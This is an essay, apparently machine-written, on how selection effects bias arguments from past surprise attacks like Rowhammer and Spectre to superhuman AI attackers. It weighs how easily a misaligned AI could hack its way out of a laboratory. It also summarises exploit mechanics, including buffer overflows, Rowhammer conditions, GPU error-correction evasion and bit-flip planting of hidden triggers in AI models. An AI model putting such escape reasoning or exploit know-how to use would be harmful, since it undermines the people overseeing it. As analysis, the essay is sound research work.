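# Selection effects in arguing from past attack classes to superhuman attackers

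## From past surprise attacks to superhuman attackers

Almost nobody expected some of the major attacks in the history of computer security. Rowhammer, published in 2014, flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Spectre, published in 2018, extracts secrets from work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards. Both worked against designs that engineers had trusted for years.

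People who expect a superhuman attacker, meaning an AI that finds and uses security flaws better than the best human teams, often cite such cases. They reason that if humans could break in through the physics of an ordinary memory chip, a much better searcher would find many more ways in, and hardly any system would be secure. Critics reply that the list of cases is biased because failed attacks and systems that withstood attack leave little record, and without them nobody can say how often a determined attacker succeeds. Much of this dispute has taken place on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, and it uses terms from both security and statistics.

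### Terms

An example from lc's *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, illustrates most of the security terms. A server asks for a password and sets aside 64 bytes of memory for it, but the programmer forgot to check the password's length. That oversight is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the system do what its owner forbids. The address the program should return to when it finishes is about 800 bytes past the end of the reserved space. An attacker who sends 868 bytes (64, then 800, then 4 for a new address) can make the program jump to code inside the message itself. That message is an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The same technique works wherever a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. Programmers call these attacks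 buffer overflows, and together they form an attack class, a family of attacks that share an underlying flaw or technique.

A proof of concept (the "POC" in lc's title) is a demonstration that an attack works at least once under stated conditions, such as against a sample program on the researcher's own machine. An attack is in the wild once real attackers use it against real targets, as when a criminal gang sends the overlong password to a bank. The flaw is a zero-day if the gang can do this before the server's maker knows about it or has fixed it.

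A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a computation that leaks what the computation should hide. A password checker that stops at the first wrong letter takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are correct, so an attacker who can time it precisely enough can recover the password letter by letter. Spectre also leaks secrets through timing. Rowhammer is not strictly a side channel, because it changes memory instead of reading a trace, but people in this debate often classify it as one.

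A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the evidence. Anyone who judges air travel by the news will overestimate how often planes crash, because the news doesn't report safe landings. Survivorship bias is a selection effect in which only the cases that passed some filter are visible, as when a business writer looks for the secret of success among companies that still exist. A base rate is the share of cases in a stated group in which an event happened. If burglars got into 3 of the 100 houses on a street last year, the base rate is 3% and the denominator is 100. The reference class is the group of past cases from which someone takes the base rate for a new case. A house on that street might also belong to the class of houses with alarms and the class of houses with a famous painting, and burglars may succeed at quite different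 rates in each.

### The case for expecting a break-in

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, gave the argument its most general basis with his idea of a rich domain. He calls a domain, or field of possible actions, rich relative to human intelligence when its options are too many and too irregular for humans to find all the best strategies, and when humans can't easily prove from its known mechanics that some outcome is out of reach. A chess game in an actual room meets both conditions, while tic-tac-toe as a logical game meets neither. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page on the reference site Arbital, lists ways to win the chess game that include bribing the opponent with candy, switching pieces while the opponent looks away, and making badly designed circuits act as a radio that reaches a nearby wireless network. Yudkowsky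 often cites a precedent for the radio, an evolutionary algorithm that turned transistors into a radio to get a clock signal.

The Arbital page replaces the vague "almost all" with a number. For any superintelligence with more options than a machine that can only report whether a statement has a proof in standard set theory, it says people should assign at least a one-in-three probability to the system being "cognitively uncontainable". This roughly means that humans cannot survey all the strategies it might use. The one-third is a stipulated minimum degree of belief, not a figure based on a tally of systems or attacks. The page also notes that physical links between things are more common than links an attacker can control. For example, a pebble thrown on Earth tugs on the moon, but this connection seems useless to an AI because no AI could isolate an effect that it controls.

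Gwern's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* suggests why richness should produce security holes in particular. Users and designers think about a computer in terms of passwords and permissions, but the machine contains only bits, and beneath the bits only electricity and heat. At some level of description, nothing corresponds to "permission". A hacker works at that level and rearranges the parts until the permission no longer matters. Gwern concludes that backdoors "must exist unless carefully engineered away". That condition matters because it leaves open how often engineers have met it.

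Gwern also contrasts the hacker with the mathematician, who restates a program in more and more abstract terms until its correctness becomes obvious. In July 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, suggested that many disputes about whether the world could withstand a superintelligent attack come down to which of these two mindsets a person has adopted. As an example of what the mathematician misses, he described an attack that varies the speed of a hard drive so that a nearby microphone can pick up data from a computer with no network connection. A person checking the software would see little significance in odd drive speeds, and a person checking the hardware would see little in a microphone, so a defender who reasons about one layer at a time will neither discover the attack nor guard against it. Taking the hacker's view, Ruthenis thought it nearly impossible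 for anything short of a superintelligence to build a system of any real complexity that would be secure against a superintelligent attack.

Rowhammer entered the debate in June 2022. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch sketched a future in which many institutions together make the whole internet "way more secure" and so able to resist rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether this meant AIs with superhuman security skills rewriting every system to be formally unhackable, even allowing for hardware flaws like Rowhammer that break the rules a chip is supposed to obey. He did not argue the point further, but he evidently had in mind that a mathematical proof of a program's security assumes the hardware behaves as specified, an assumption Rowhammer violates.

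Security professionals have begun to voice similar worries. Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* (2026) quoted Facebook's former chief information security officer, who thought it "quite possible" that no code written in memory-unsafe languages without formal methods is secure against superintelligent bug-finding machines. Memory-unsafe languages, such as C, permit buffer overflows.

Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

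1. Attack classes that defenders had not foreseen have kept appearing.
2. Each of them defeated defences that competent people thought sound.
3. More such classes remain undiscovered.
4. An attacker more capable than any human team would find them.
5. So a given system, built by humans, would fall to such an attacker.

The historical premises are the safest, although "each" in premise 2 overstates the pattern, because an attack class can surprise everybody and still fail against most of the defences it meets. Premise 3 extends the pattern into the future, and evidence that many vulnerabilities remain is easy to mistake for support for it. Quillette reports that a language model can search for bugs a thousand times and find new ones on every run, with no guarantee that it has found them all. That is a good reason to expect many more vulnerabilities but a weaker reason to expect new attack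 classes, because the thousandth bug may be another buffer overflow. A large enough supply of familiar flaws would still let a superhuman attacker into many systems without any surprise like Rowhammer, and a forecast based on that supply does not need premise 3.

*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a LessWrong post, objects to premise 4 on the grounds that believers in hidden bugs imagine a world with a single actor. It points out that a large share of the world's thinking power, human and machine, already goes into finding bugs in the Linux kernel and common processors, so specialised teams would have found and used any bug near the limit of what is discoverable. This is a fair point about an AI slightly better than its rivals, but it is much weaker against an AI far ahead of everyone else, which could find bugs that those teams could not.

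The largest gap lies between premise 4 and the conclusion. Even if undiscovered attack classes exist and the AI finds them, one of them has to work against this particular target, and the AI has to be able to reach the target before its owner fixes the vulnerability. One participant in the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, who suspected that most complex systems are hackable, granted that someone could build a perfect tic-tac-toe player that nobody could hack without physically tampering with it. Ruthenis avoids this counterexample by limiting his claim to systems of some complexity. But if some systems are safe and others are not, anyone arguing from past surprises has to show which kind the target is.

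### What one surprise proves and what needs a count

The argument conflates an existence claim with a frequency claim. Premise 3 is the existence claim that attacks nobody has foreseen exist against some systems. The conclusion is the frequency claim that most systems, or a particular system, would fall to such an attack.

One genuine surprise is enough to show that unforeseen attack classes exist, however the example was chosen. Rowhammer is a real case even if someone found it by searching the whole history of computing for the most alarming one. Strictly, it proves only that an unforeseen attack class existed before 2014. Extending the claim to today requires the modest assumption that the present list of attack classes is not the first complete one. Yudkowsky's remark to Critch requires nothing more. Someone who claims a guarantee has to rule out every failure, and one past failure of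 the hardware assumption is a good reason to ask how the guarantee covers the next.

The frequency claim is another matter, because it needs a denominator. Suppose that a group contains *N* systems, of which attackers broke *k*, so that the base rate is *k*/*N*. Suppose also that a break has probability *r* of entering the public record, and that a system which held has probability *q* of entering it as a success for the defence. The expected number of recorded breaks is then *kr*, the expected number of recorded successes for the defence is (*N* − *k*)*q*, and the share of breaks in the record comes out at about

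*kr* / (*kr* + (*N* − *k*)*q*).

Take 1,000 systems of which attackers broke 20, and let the record catch 90% of breaks and 1% of the systems that held. It will then contain about 18 breaks and 10 successful defences. A reader of that record would see attackers winning nearly two times in three, when the true figure is 2%. If *q* is zero, as it is in a list of famous attacks, the share of breaks is 100% whether attackers broke 20 systems or 500. (The numbers are invented; how large *r* and *q* are in practice is an empirical question, and *r* too can be well below 1, because some attackers keep their successes secret.)

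Ruthenis's conclusion is nearly the strongest kind of frequency claim. The former security chief's remark comes close to being as strong, though he offers it only as a possibility and only about certain kinds of software. A list of surprises cannot support either claim on its own. Both can also draw on the argument about rich domains and layers, which does not depend on how anyone sampled past attacks. If permissions do not exist at the level of bits and heat, that is true of systems nobody has attacked as well as of broken ones. This argument gives reason to expect gaps between a designer's picture of a machine and the machine itself, but it does not show how often attackers can use them. Some gaps give an attacker nothing to steer, and only experience with real systems can show how many are like this.

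### The selection objection

The selection objection is that people cite the cases they were most likely to hear about, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed. First, people overlook systems that nobody broke; lc's example is the Fortune 500 company that does not suffer a ransomware attack. Second, some attack classes stayed theoretical. Replying directly to Yudkowsky's Rowhammer remark in 2022, a commenter called anonymousaisafety argued that the attack needs so many favourable conditions that it hardly matters outside research. The post against single-actor thinking likewise calls new exploits such as Spectre very minor and difficult to use for profit. Third, people remember the warning that came true and, as lc complains, have forgotten the false alarm three years later; lc thinks the incentives of researchers and journalists make this worse. A July 2025 reply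 to Ruthenis brought these points together and called the result a "reverse survivor bias", since stories about hacking leave out the computers that came through unharmed, whereas ordinary survivorship bias hides the failures.

None of this challenges the existence claim. Anonymousaisafety accepts that Rowhammer can be shown to work, but disputes what follows for a machine that runs no outside code and accepts very little input. On this view, such a machine can be effectively unhackable, and human engineers can already build one. This flatly contradicts Ruthenis's conclusion, and it rests more on an engineer's account of how carefully built systems work than on statistics. It also rests on the word of an anonymous commenter, as the person who cited it in reply to Ruthenis acknowledged.

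Not all the critics think humanity would be safe. In the same reply to Ruthenis, the critic grants that an uncontrolled, misaligned superintelligence would eventually kill billions of people or everyone, but considers the timing important. If breaking into well-defended computers is harder than the folklore suggests, an AI that wants to escape from a laboratory may need longer to do it, which would give the people trying to control it more time to work.

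## How failed attacks drop out of the record

An attacker who gets nowhere usually has nothing to publish and no reason to tell anyone. The earlier formula for broken and unbroken systems shows the effect of that silence once it is applied to single attempts. If a share *p* of all attempts succeeds, and successes and failures enter the record at rates *s* and *f*, the share of successes in the record is

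*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 5% of 1,000 attempts succeed (*p*), there are 50 successes and 950 failures. If the record includes 80% of successes (*s*) and 1% of failures (*f*), it contains 40 successes and nine or ten failures. About 81% of recorded attempts therefore succeeded, compared with 5% of all attempts.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The filter multiplies the true odds of success by *s*/*f*, which here is 80, so odds of 1 to 19 in reality become 80 to 19 in the record. Only this ratio affects the bias, so if both rates fell to a tenth of their value, the record would contain a tenth as many attacks but the same share of successes. For the same reason, a longer list of famous attacks is no more representative than a short one. The table gives the recorded share of successes for several ratios.

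| *s*/*f* | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| 8 | 7% | 30% | 67% |
| 80 | 45% | 81% | 95% |

A recorded share of 81% could therefore come from a true rate of 5% if the ratio is 80, or about 35% if the ratio is 8. Choosing between these requires some knowledge of the failures. Attackers who keep their successes secret lower *s*, which shrinks the bias and could reverse it.

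Nobody seems to have measured how much more often successful computer attacks are recorded than failed ones, but social science offers a rough comparison. Stanford researchers followed 221 studies whose full history was available, published or not. Time reported that about 20% of the studies with null results were published, compared with about 60% of those with strong results. If successful attacks were also three times as likely to be recorded as failed ones, a true success rate of 5% would appear as 14%.

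An attack passes through several filters before someone cites it in an argument about AI. It has to be published, covered by the press, repeated in later surveys and talks, and remembered by the person arguing. The ratios multiply, so if each of these four stages favoured successful attacks by 3 to 1, together they would favour them by 81 to 1. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a ratio as high as 80 to 1 does not require an extreme bias at any one stage.

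### Why alarm gets through

In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc gives four reasons why people in computer security believe alarming claims too readily. One is that uneventful outcomes go unnoticed, which lowers *f* and distorts how people judge forecasters. A vague prediction that companies will have security incidents always comes true somewhere. Someone who correctly dismissed an attack as unimportant gets no credit, because the answer looks obvious in hindsight. lc thinks the best strategy for a pundit is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and "collect oracle points" when half of it does.

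Alarm about attacks also brings pay and prestige. If a hardware attack turns out to be useless in practice, researchers lose a reason for employers to pay them to defend against it, and journalists lose a story. The field also attracts people who already believe that computer security is a large social problem they can help solve. lc thinks this is especially true of those who specialise in attacks, and that it makes them receptive to bad news about companies' defences.

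lc considers the fourth reason the worst: unskilled hackers misjudge defenders. It is easy to write an account of an exploit that an ordinary security-aware engineer will believe, and newcomers are often shocked by how many of their attacks "almost" work. lc's explanation is that the engineers on the other side saw them coming. The people who run Amazon's cloud servers, for instance, choose small technical details with such attacks in mind, and most security professionals have never heard of those details.

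Unlike the other three, this mistake records failures as successes, which the formula does not allow for. If 2% of the 950 failures in the example are recorded as successes, they add 19 false successes to the 40 real ones. The recorded success rate rises to 86%, and about a third of the recorded successes were actually failures.

lc offers no counts for any of this, and the remarks about motives are one writer's impression. There is some evidence that unsound claims are common, though. Google pays outside researchers who report flaws in its products, and its engineers assess every report. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), which uses Google's internal data, most reports do not lead to any product bug. This is not a count of failed attacks, since a report may simply repeat an earlier one, but anyone who looks only at the bugs Google fixed will miss most of the claims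 that researchers made.

Hackers have a norm against imaginary attacks, "POC or GTFO", which roughly means "show a working demonstration or go away". lc illustrates it with two versions of an imaginary 1980s conversation between a partygoer and the developer of fingerd, a small network program. In the version without the norm, the partygoer worries that an overlong message could overwrite the program's code, and the two agree to make that part of memory read-only. The change protects against something that normally could not happen anyway, and years later a different attack brings down most of the internet.

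In the other version, the developer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with the overlong-password attack, which works against a sample program. The partygoer then suggests a better defence, preventing the machine from running code in the part of memory that holds the message, and the developer agrees. The internet still goes down in lc's story, because a clever attacker gets around this defence too. But the defenders at least understood the problem, and could have used a real example to reason about what an attacker might try next.

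The norm removes the 19 imaginary successes from the record, but it doesn't add the missing failures. A hacker who spends eight weeks on an attack that never works earns no status by reporting it. The norm also discourages correct warnings that nobody can demonstrate yet, which is a problem in a debate about machines that do not yet exist. One reviewer of lc's post suggested a gentler rule for such cases, "POC || admit you're unsure".

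### What researchers and databases keep

Academic publishing also favours attacks that work. In 2012 researchers founded the LASER workshop to publish unsuccessful security experiments alongside successful ones. Peisert (2016), the workshop's programme chair that year, explained in *Sean Peisert on the Value of Failed Experiments in Cybersecurity* that even when a research idea works, the main paper typically includes only the successful experiments and leaves out "the rocky path to get there".

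Part of this preference is deliberate. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), a paper on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data, recommends that researchers test their attacks against realistic base rates, and acknowledges that the vulnerabilities would then look less severe. But it also asks conference committees not to reject a novel attack for being low-risk, because it may inspire a dangerous one later. This is reasonable advice for a conference, but it fills the proceedings with attacks accepted for their novelty, and a reader who treats them as a sample of serious threats will be misled.

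Prestige also plays a part. A column in Communications of the ACM remarks that "Fear sells!" and that headlines help with conference attendance, readership and tenure cases. It also asks whether there is any point in publishing attacks on systems that nobody designed to resist them. Cars and medical devices were recent examples, since manufacturers had added wireless links to products that were once closed. Choosing such targets raises *p* itself, so even a complete log of academic attempts, failures included, would overstate how often attacks succeed against well-defended systems.

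Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, measured the preference for attack research in one branch of the field, the security of AI systems. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 survey papers and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was much higher at the four main security conferences, between 1.95 and 3.5. At NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

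The overall figure depends heavily on which surveys Zhang included. One on provable robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, while another on attacks that need no inside knowledge of the model cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. None of these ratios estimates *s*/*f*, because a defence paper is not a failed attack.

Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is more useful here. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, because its claim "need only be existential". A defence paper has to show that its method works across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Companies also tend to keep their working defences private, so public research understates how much defence exists. Zhang takes seriously the reply that a young field has to identify threats before it can counter them, but points out that the imbalance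 increased as the field grew.

The press also misses some successful attacks, especially less visible ones. EuRepoC, a research group that keeps a database of cyber incidents, compared its records with coverage in the EU's media. Its *EU Media Reporting Tracker Oct 2023* (2023) found that the press under-reported quieter incidents such as data theft, although these often do more harm than the website defacements and traffic floods that got the attention.

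Christey and Martin each helped to run a large vulnerability database, and in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) they warn against relying on the totals, even though such databases look more systematic than news coverage or conference papers. They trace how a flaw gets in. A researcher chooses a piece of software, examines it with familiar tools, finds at least one vulnerability and may or may not disclose it. The maintainers may then miss the disclosure or reject it. When a disclosure is vague, they often score it for the worst possible impact, which exaggerates its severity. A researcher who finds nothing never appears in the database, so its *f* is exactly zero and it cannot give a success rate however complete it becomes.

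### Why a quiet year proves so little

Better record-keeping would not remove the whole imbalance. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that part of the imbalance is logical, because a break can refute the claim that a system is secure, but no observation can refute the claim that it is insecure.

1. To call a system secure is to say that certain bad outcomes will not happen, with no date after which the promise expires.
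2. Without a time limit, the claim that something will happen can turn out to be true but can never turn out to be false. If someone says that a thief will guess a six-character bank password, ten years without a theft do not refute it, because the theft may come tomorrow.
3. So people can observe that a system is insecure, by seeing it broken, but can never observe that it is secure.
4. To refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, someone would have to point to a secure system that lacks it. By step 3, nobody can ever identify one.
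5. The claim that a precaution is sufficient is different, because a single break refutes it. But anyone who upgrades "this is enough" to "this is required" has moved to a claim that no evidence can touch.

Herley concludes that self-correction in security works in only one direction. A new attack, or even speculation about one, can be grounds for adding a precaution, but no observation can be grounds for removing one.

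A protocol can survive for years and still be insecure. In 1978, Needham and Schroeder published a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity. Eighteen years later, Lowe showed how a dishonest participant could run two sessions at once and impersonate one of the parties. Anyone who had called the protocol insecure in 1990 would have been right, but would have had no attack to cite as evidence.

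Formal proof does not avoid this problem, because every proof starts from assumptions about the attacker. If a designer wrongly assumes that an attacker cannot do something, a successful attack will expose the error, but no observation will ever show that a designer was too pessimistic in assuming that an attacker can do something.

Experts tell users to make every password strong and never reuse one. Herley points out that following both rules for 100 accounts, at 40 random bits each, means memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each rule was sufficient against some attack, but experts treated them all as necessary and so asked users to do something impossible.

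### Whether belief has to drift

Herley's argument concerns outright refutation, but evidence can weaken a belief about insecurity without refuting it. The argument therefore doesn't imply that such beliefs can only grow stronger.

Suppose someone gives even odds that a system is weak. Attackers would have a 30% chance of breaking a weak system in any year, and would never break a sound one. After one quiet year the probability that the system is weak falls from 50% to 41%, and after five it falls to 14%. It keeps falling with each quiet year but, as Herley points out, never reaches zero. This holds only if attackers kept trying and someone would have noticed a break.

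Putting a date on the claim also makes it falsifiable again, since "Attackers will break this system by the end of next year" could prove false. Herley similarly recommends stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Research on attacks sometimes lowers the estimate of a threat. Zhang cites a survey of attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model shares during training. The survey found that some of these attacks were weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

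In practice, beliefs drift because Herley's asymmetry combines with a low *f*. A quiet year weakens a belief only among people who hear about it, and people who follow security through papers and news hear mostly about breaks. An argument for relaxing a precaution can also lose support without any new evidence. Herley's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a set of slides on the same subject, describes a dispute over whether websites should stop hiding passwords behind dots as people type them. In June 2009 Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, agreed that they should. A huge online argument followed, and a week later he wrote that he had "probably" been wrong. One anecdote doesn't establish a trend, but beliefs in the field do seem to outlast their justification. Talbot, Frincke and Bishop wrote in *Demythifying Cybersecurity* (2010) that myths support much of the field's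 practice, and that many of them grew out of something that was once true.

Replies to Herley have mostly been informal. In a comment on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a Schneier on Security post about the paper, a reader objected that "secure" is a spectrum, so one can only ask how secure something is and against whom. Herley had anticipated this objection. The claim that a precaution improves security is also unfalsifiable if its defenders can explain away every null result, and they usually can. The precaution may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, like lifeboats on a ship that doesn't sink. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that a fair test would take millions of users and several years.

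*Guarantees in Security* (2024) comes closer to a scholarly answer. It proposes that security claims should develop as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought theories and even theorems do, by improving as people find counterexamples. This describes well how a claim like "this protocol is safe" improves after each break. It helps less with "this protocol is unsafe", because Herley argues that no counterexample to such a claim can turn up.

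The argument from past surprises is open to this criticism. Herley objects to the condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can ever show that an attacker was motivated enough. "Given a sufficiently intelligent attacker" has the same problem, since if a system survives one AI, a believer can always say that a smarter one would have broken it. That doesn't make the belief false, but its supporters need to specify the attacker's capability, access and time. The opposing claim, that a carefully built machine which runs no outside code is effectively unhackable, is easier to refute, since a single break would be enough.

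### Counting breaks instead of systems

Even a record that included every failure could mislead someone who counted the wrong thing. In the history of science, the pessimistic induction is the argument that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably are too. The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2002 that this argument may make that counting error, which he called the turnover fallacy.

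Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, explains the fallacy with a company whose board has ten members. A new member learns that the board has changed 240 times in ten years and concludes that most of the current members will be gone within a year. But nine of them may have served for the whole decade while the tenth seat changed hands 240 times. The number of changes makes it very likely that someone will leave soon, but it is almost no evidence about whether any particular member will.

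Suppose ten products are on sale for ten years. Attackers break one of them nine times, its maker replaces it with a new version each time, and nobody breaks the other nine. Only 10% of the products are ever broken, but someone who hears of nine breaks among ten products may think most of them are insecure. Counting versions is also misleading, because the weak product accounts for ten of the 19 versions sold and all nine of the broken ones, so 47% of versions are broken. If attackers had broken it twenty times, the figure would be 67%, even though nobody had broken the other nine products.

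Lange's remedy was to change the pessimist's premise to the claim that at most times in the past, most of the theories then accepted were false. This is much harder to establish than the claim that most theories ever accepted were false. The equivalent claim in security is that at most times, attackers could break most of the systems then in use, and a list of surprises, however long, does not show this.

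Real counts of vulnerabilities are prone to the same error. Christey and Martin describe two researchers who, from 2012, caused a huge spike in the count for a single product by concentrating on it. In August 2008, one person using a simple method caused a spike across the whole database in one type of flaw, in which an attacker tricks a program into following a misleading link to a file. Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to security. One prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems stopped publishing them because they gave his new business an advantage. Databases also use different units of counting, so one may list ten related flaws as ten entries and another as one.

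Saatsi does not think the fallacy defeats the pessimistic induction. In its best-known form, he argues, the induction is an argument that success is not a reliable sign of truth, rather than a prediction that current theories will be replaced. It therefore doesn't matter whether the false theories were spread across science or concentrated in one area. A parallel argument in security would be that expert confidence is not a reliable sign that a design is sound, since experts trusted so many designs that were later broken.

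This is a better argument than counting breaks, but the selection effect also affects it. An attack surprises people only if they trusted the system beforehand, so every entry on a list of surprises is a case of misplaced trust. Experts could be right about 98 of every 100 designs they trust and the list would look the same. Saatsi's defence also assumes that past and present theories do not differ in any observable way that bears on their truth, whereas systems often differ in observable ways that bear on their security. A product that has withstood ten years of serious attacks has evidence in its favour that a new one lacks, at least against the kinds of attack people tried.

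Counting breaks is the right method when the attacker doesn't care which target falls. The new board member could be confident that somebody would leave soon, and an attacker content to break into any of the ten products can be just as confident that the weak one will fall again. The count of breaks is therefore a reasonable guide to whether an AI could get a foothold on some computer somewhere. It is hardly relevant to whether an AI could get out of a particular laboratory, which should be estimated from the share of systems like that laboratory's that have ever been broken into.

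### What the correction leaves standing

Someone who believes in superhuman attackers can accept every correction so far and still be worried. The corrections lower the estimated frequency of success, but they don't weaken the claim that unforeseen attacks exist, since one real case is enough to establish it. The believer can also argue that a low frequency may not matter much. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting in at least once. An AI that can make many attempts quickly and with few resources would be almost as likely to get in eventually with a success rate of 5% as with one of 81%.

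This is a serious reply, but it assumes that the attempts are independent. A success rate of 5% could mean that attackers break into any system about once in twenty attempts, or that they always break into 5% of systems and never into the rest. In the second case, an attacker who can choose among many targets will still find a weak one before long, but the chance of breaking into one particular system stays at 5% however often the attacker tries. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how often attackers tried the same target and failed, and people are least likely to record those attempts.

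## Attacks demonstrated in research and rarely used

Some attacks are recorded as successes although nobody is known to have used them on a victim. Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer, the leading example, dozens of times since 2014, but *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner et al., 2025) reports no known case outside academia. Anyone estimating how often attacks succeed has to decide whether to count such an attack as a break, which depends on why attackers have not used it.

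### How Rowhammer works

A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the machine has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading a row makes the rows beside it leak a little faster. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

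This has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4, and to 4,800 in a low-power version of DDR4.

A flipped bit is a security problem because programs share the same memory chips. The operating system gives each program its own region of memory, and the processor enforces the boundaries by consulting tables that are also stored in memory. The memory row next to the attacker's may belong to another program or hold part of those tables. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) built two attacks in which the attacking program accessed only memory it was allowed to use. One flipped bits in the tables to gain control of the operating system's core, and the other escaped from Native Client, a sealed environment for running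 untrusted code.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that a program accesses suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows at a time, and attackers have learned to evade it by also accessing decoy rows. *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, Jattke's doctoral dissertation, starts from the finding that the version in DDR4 memory fails on roughly a third of devices. A stricter defence would count accesses to every row. The industry has approved a standard for this, but according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, current systems with DDR5, the latest generation of main memory, do not support it.

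### What the attack needs

Anonymousaisafety, the LessWrong commenter who answered Yudkowsky's remark about Rowhammer in 2022, argued that the attack works only if a long list of conditions holds. In shortened form, they are:

1. The attacker knows exactly what hardware and software the target uses, and which bits in memory are worth flipping.
2. The target runs the attacker's code.
3. That code runs without interruption for anywhere from minutes to days.
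4. Nothing on the target finds and repairs flipped bits quickly enough to stop the attack.
5. The target does not consist of several computers that compare their answers and outvote a faulty one.
6. The target does not crash, although flipping bits in roughly the right place usually crashes it.

A laptop can easily meet the second and third conditions. A satellite's control computer may meet neither, because it runs fixed code from memory that software cannot change.

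Research since 2022 has weakened some of these conditions, time most of all, and left others intact. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested and took full control of an ordinary DDR5 machine with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reported the researchers' warning that memory chips already in use can't be updated and will stay vulnerable for years. However, tripling the refresh rate stopped this particular attack.

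The condition about repairing flipped bits has also weakened, most clearly on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. In 2025 Lin and colleagues carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits in the parts of its memory they tested, and a single well-placed flip cut the accuracy of AI models by between 56% and 80%. They assumed the card's error correction was off, and Nvidia, the card's maker, recommended turning it on.

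A year later, the same Toronto group produced about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte on the same model of card (Lin, Qu and colleagues, *GPUThor*, 2026). Error correction on these cards repairs one wrong bit in a block of data and detects two, but it can miss three. Even two can be enough for an attack, because the card takes about ten milliseconds to shut down after detecting them, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in the meantime. The researchers gained privileges the system should have denied them even with error correction switched on.

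GPUThor also supports the commenter's point about crashes. About once an hour, the attack caused an error that the card could not correct, and each error made the card unusable until someone reset it. After nine such errors in one section of memory, the card reports itself as defective. This makes the attack a poor choice for an intruder who needs to stay hidden, though someone who only wants to disable a shared machine might not mind.

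Recent work supports the claim that Rowhammer attackers need to know the hardware. Earlier attacks failed completely on a recent Intel processor design, until a reworked version in *ρHammer* (2025) flipped more than 2,000 bits a minute. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) addresses a related problem in using Rowhammer to plant a hidden trigger in an AI model. Every memory device flips a different set of bits, so an attack designed without regard to the device works unreliably. ROBBIN therefore maps the device's vulnerable bits first and designs the attack around them, which brought the success rate close to 90% on each of three chips. Google likewise says that an attacker has to understand the specific memory system in depth. The attacker doesn't necessarily need this knowledge in advance, because a program already running on the target may be able to work it out there.

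All the DDR5 and GPU attacks described here need to run code on the target, as the commenter said. The attack on error-corrected cards, for example, assumes an attacker who can already run programs on the card, as a cloud customer can. But many machines run strangers' code all day, because web pages contain programs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) dates the first Rowhammer attack from inside a browser to 2015. *Rowhammer in the Wild*, a 2025 conference talk by Heckel, Adamsky and Gruss, listed among the year's advances a browser-language version that works on current DDR4 systems.

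Researchers have also found ways around this condition. One attack, Nethammer, flips bits by flooding a machine with network traffic. Anonymousaisafety dismissed it because the attacker cannot choose which bits flip, and because any network switch that limits traffic will stop it. In *Throwhammer*, Tatar and colleagues (2018) took over a program on a server purely by sending it packets, but this required a fast, specialised data-centre network that lets one machine access another's memory directly. Neither attack threatens a machine that accepts only a small amount of traffic in a fixed format.

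None of these attacks targeted a group of computers that vote on their answers, so that condition also holds. The list is therefore still a good guide to which machines are safe from Rowhammer, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the attack altogether, because shared cloud servers and personal computers with browsers meet many of the conditions by design.

### From the laboratory to ordinary machines

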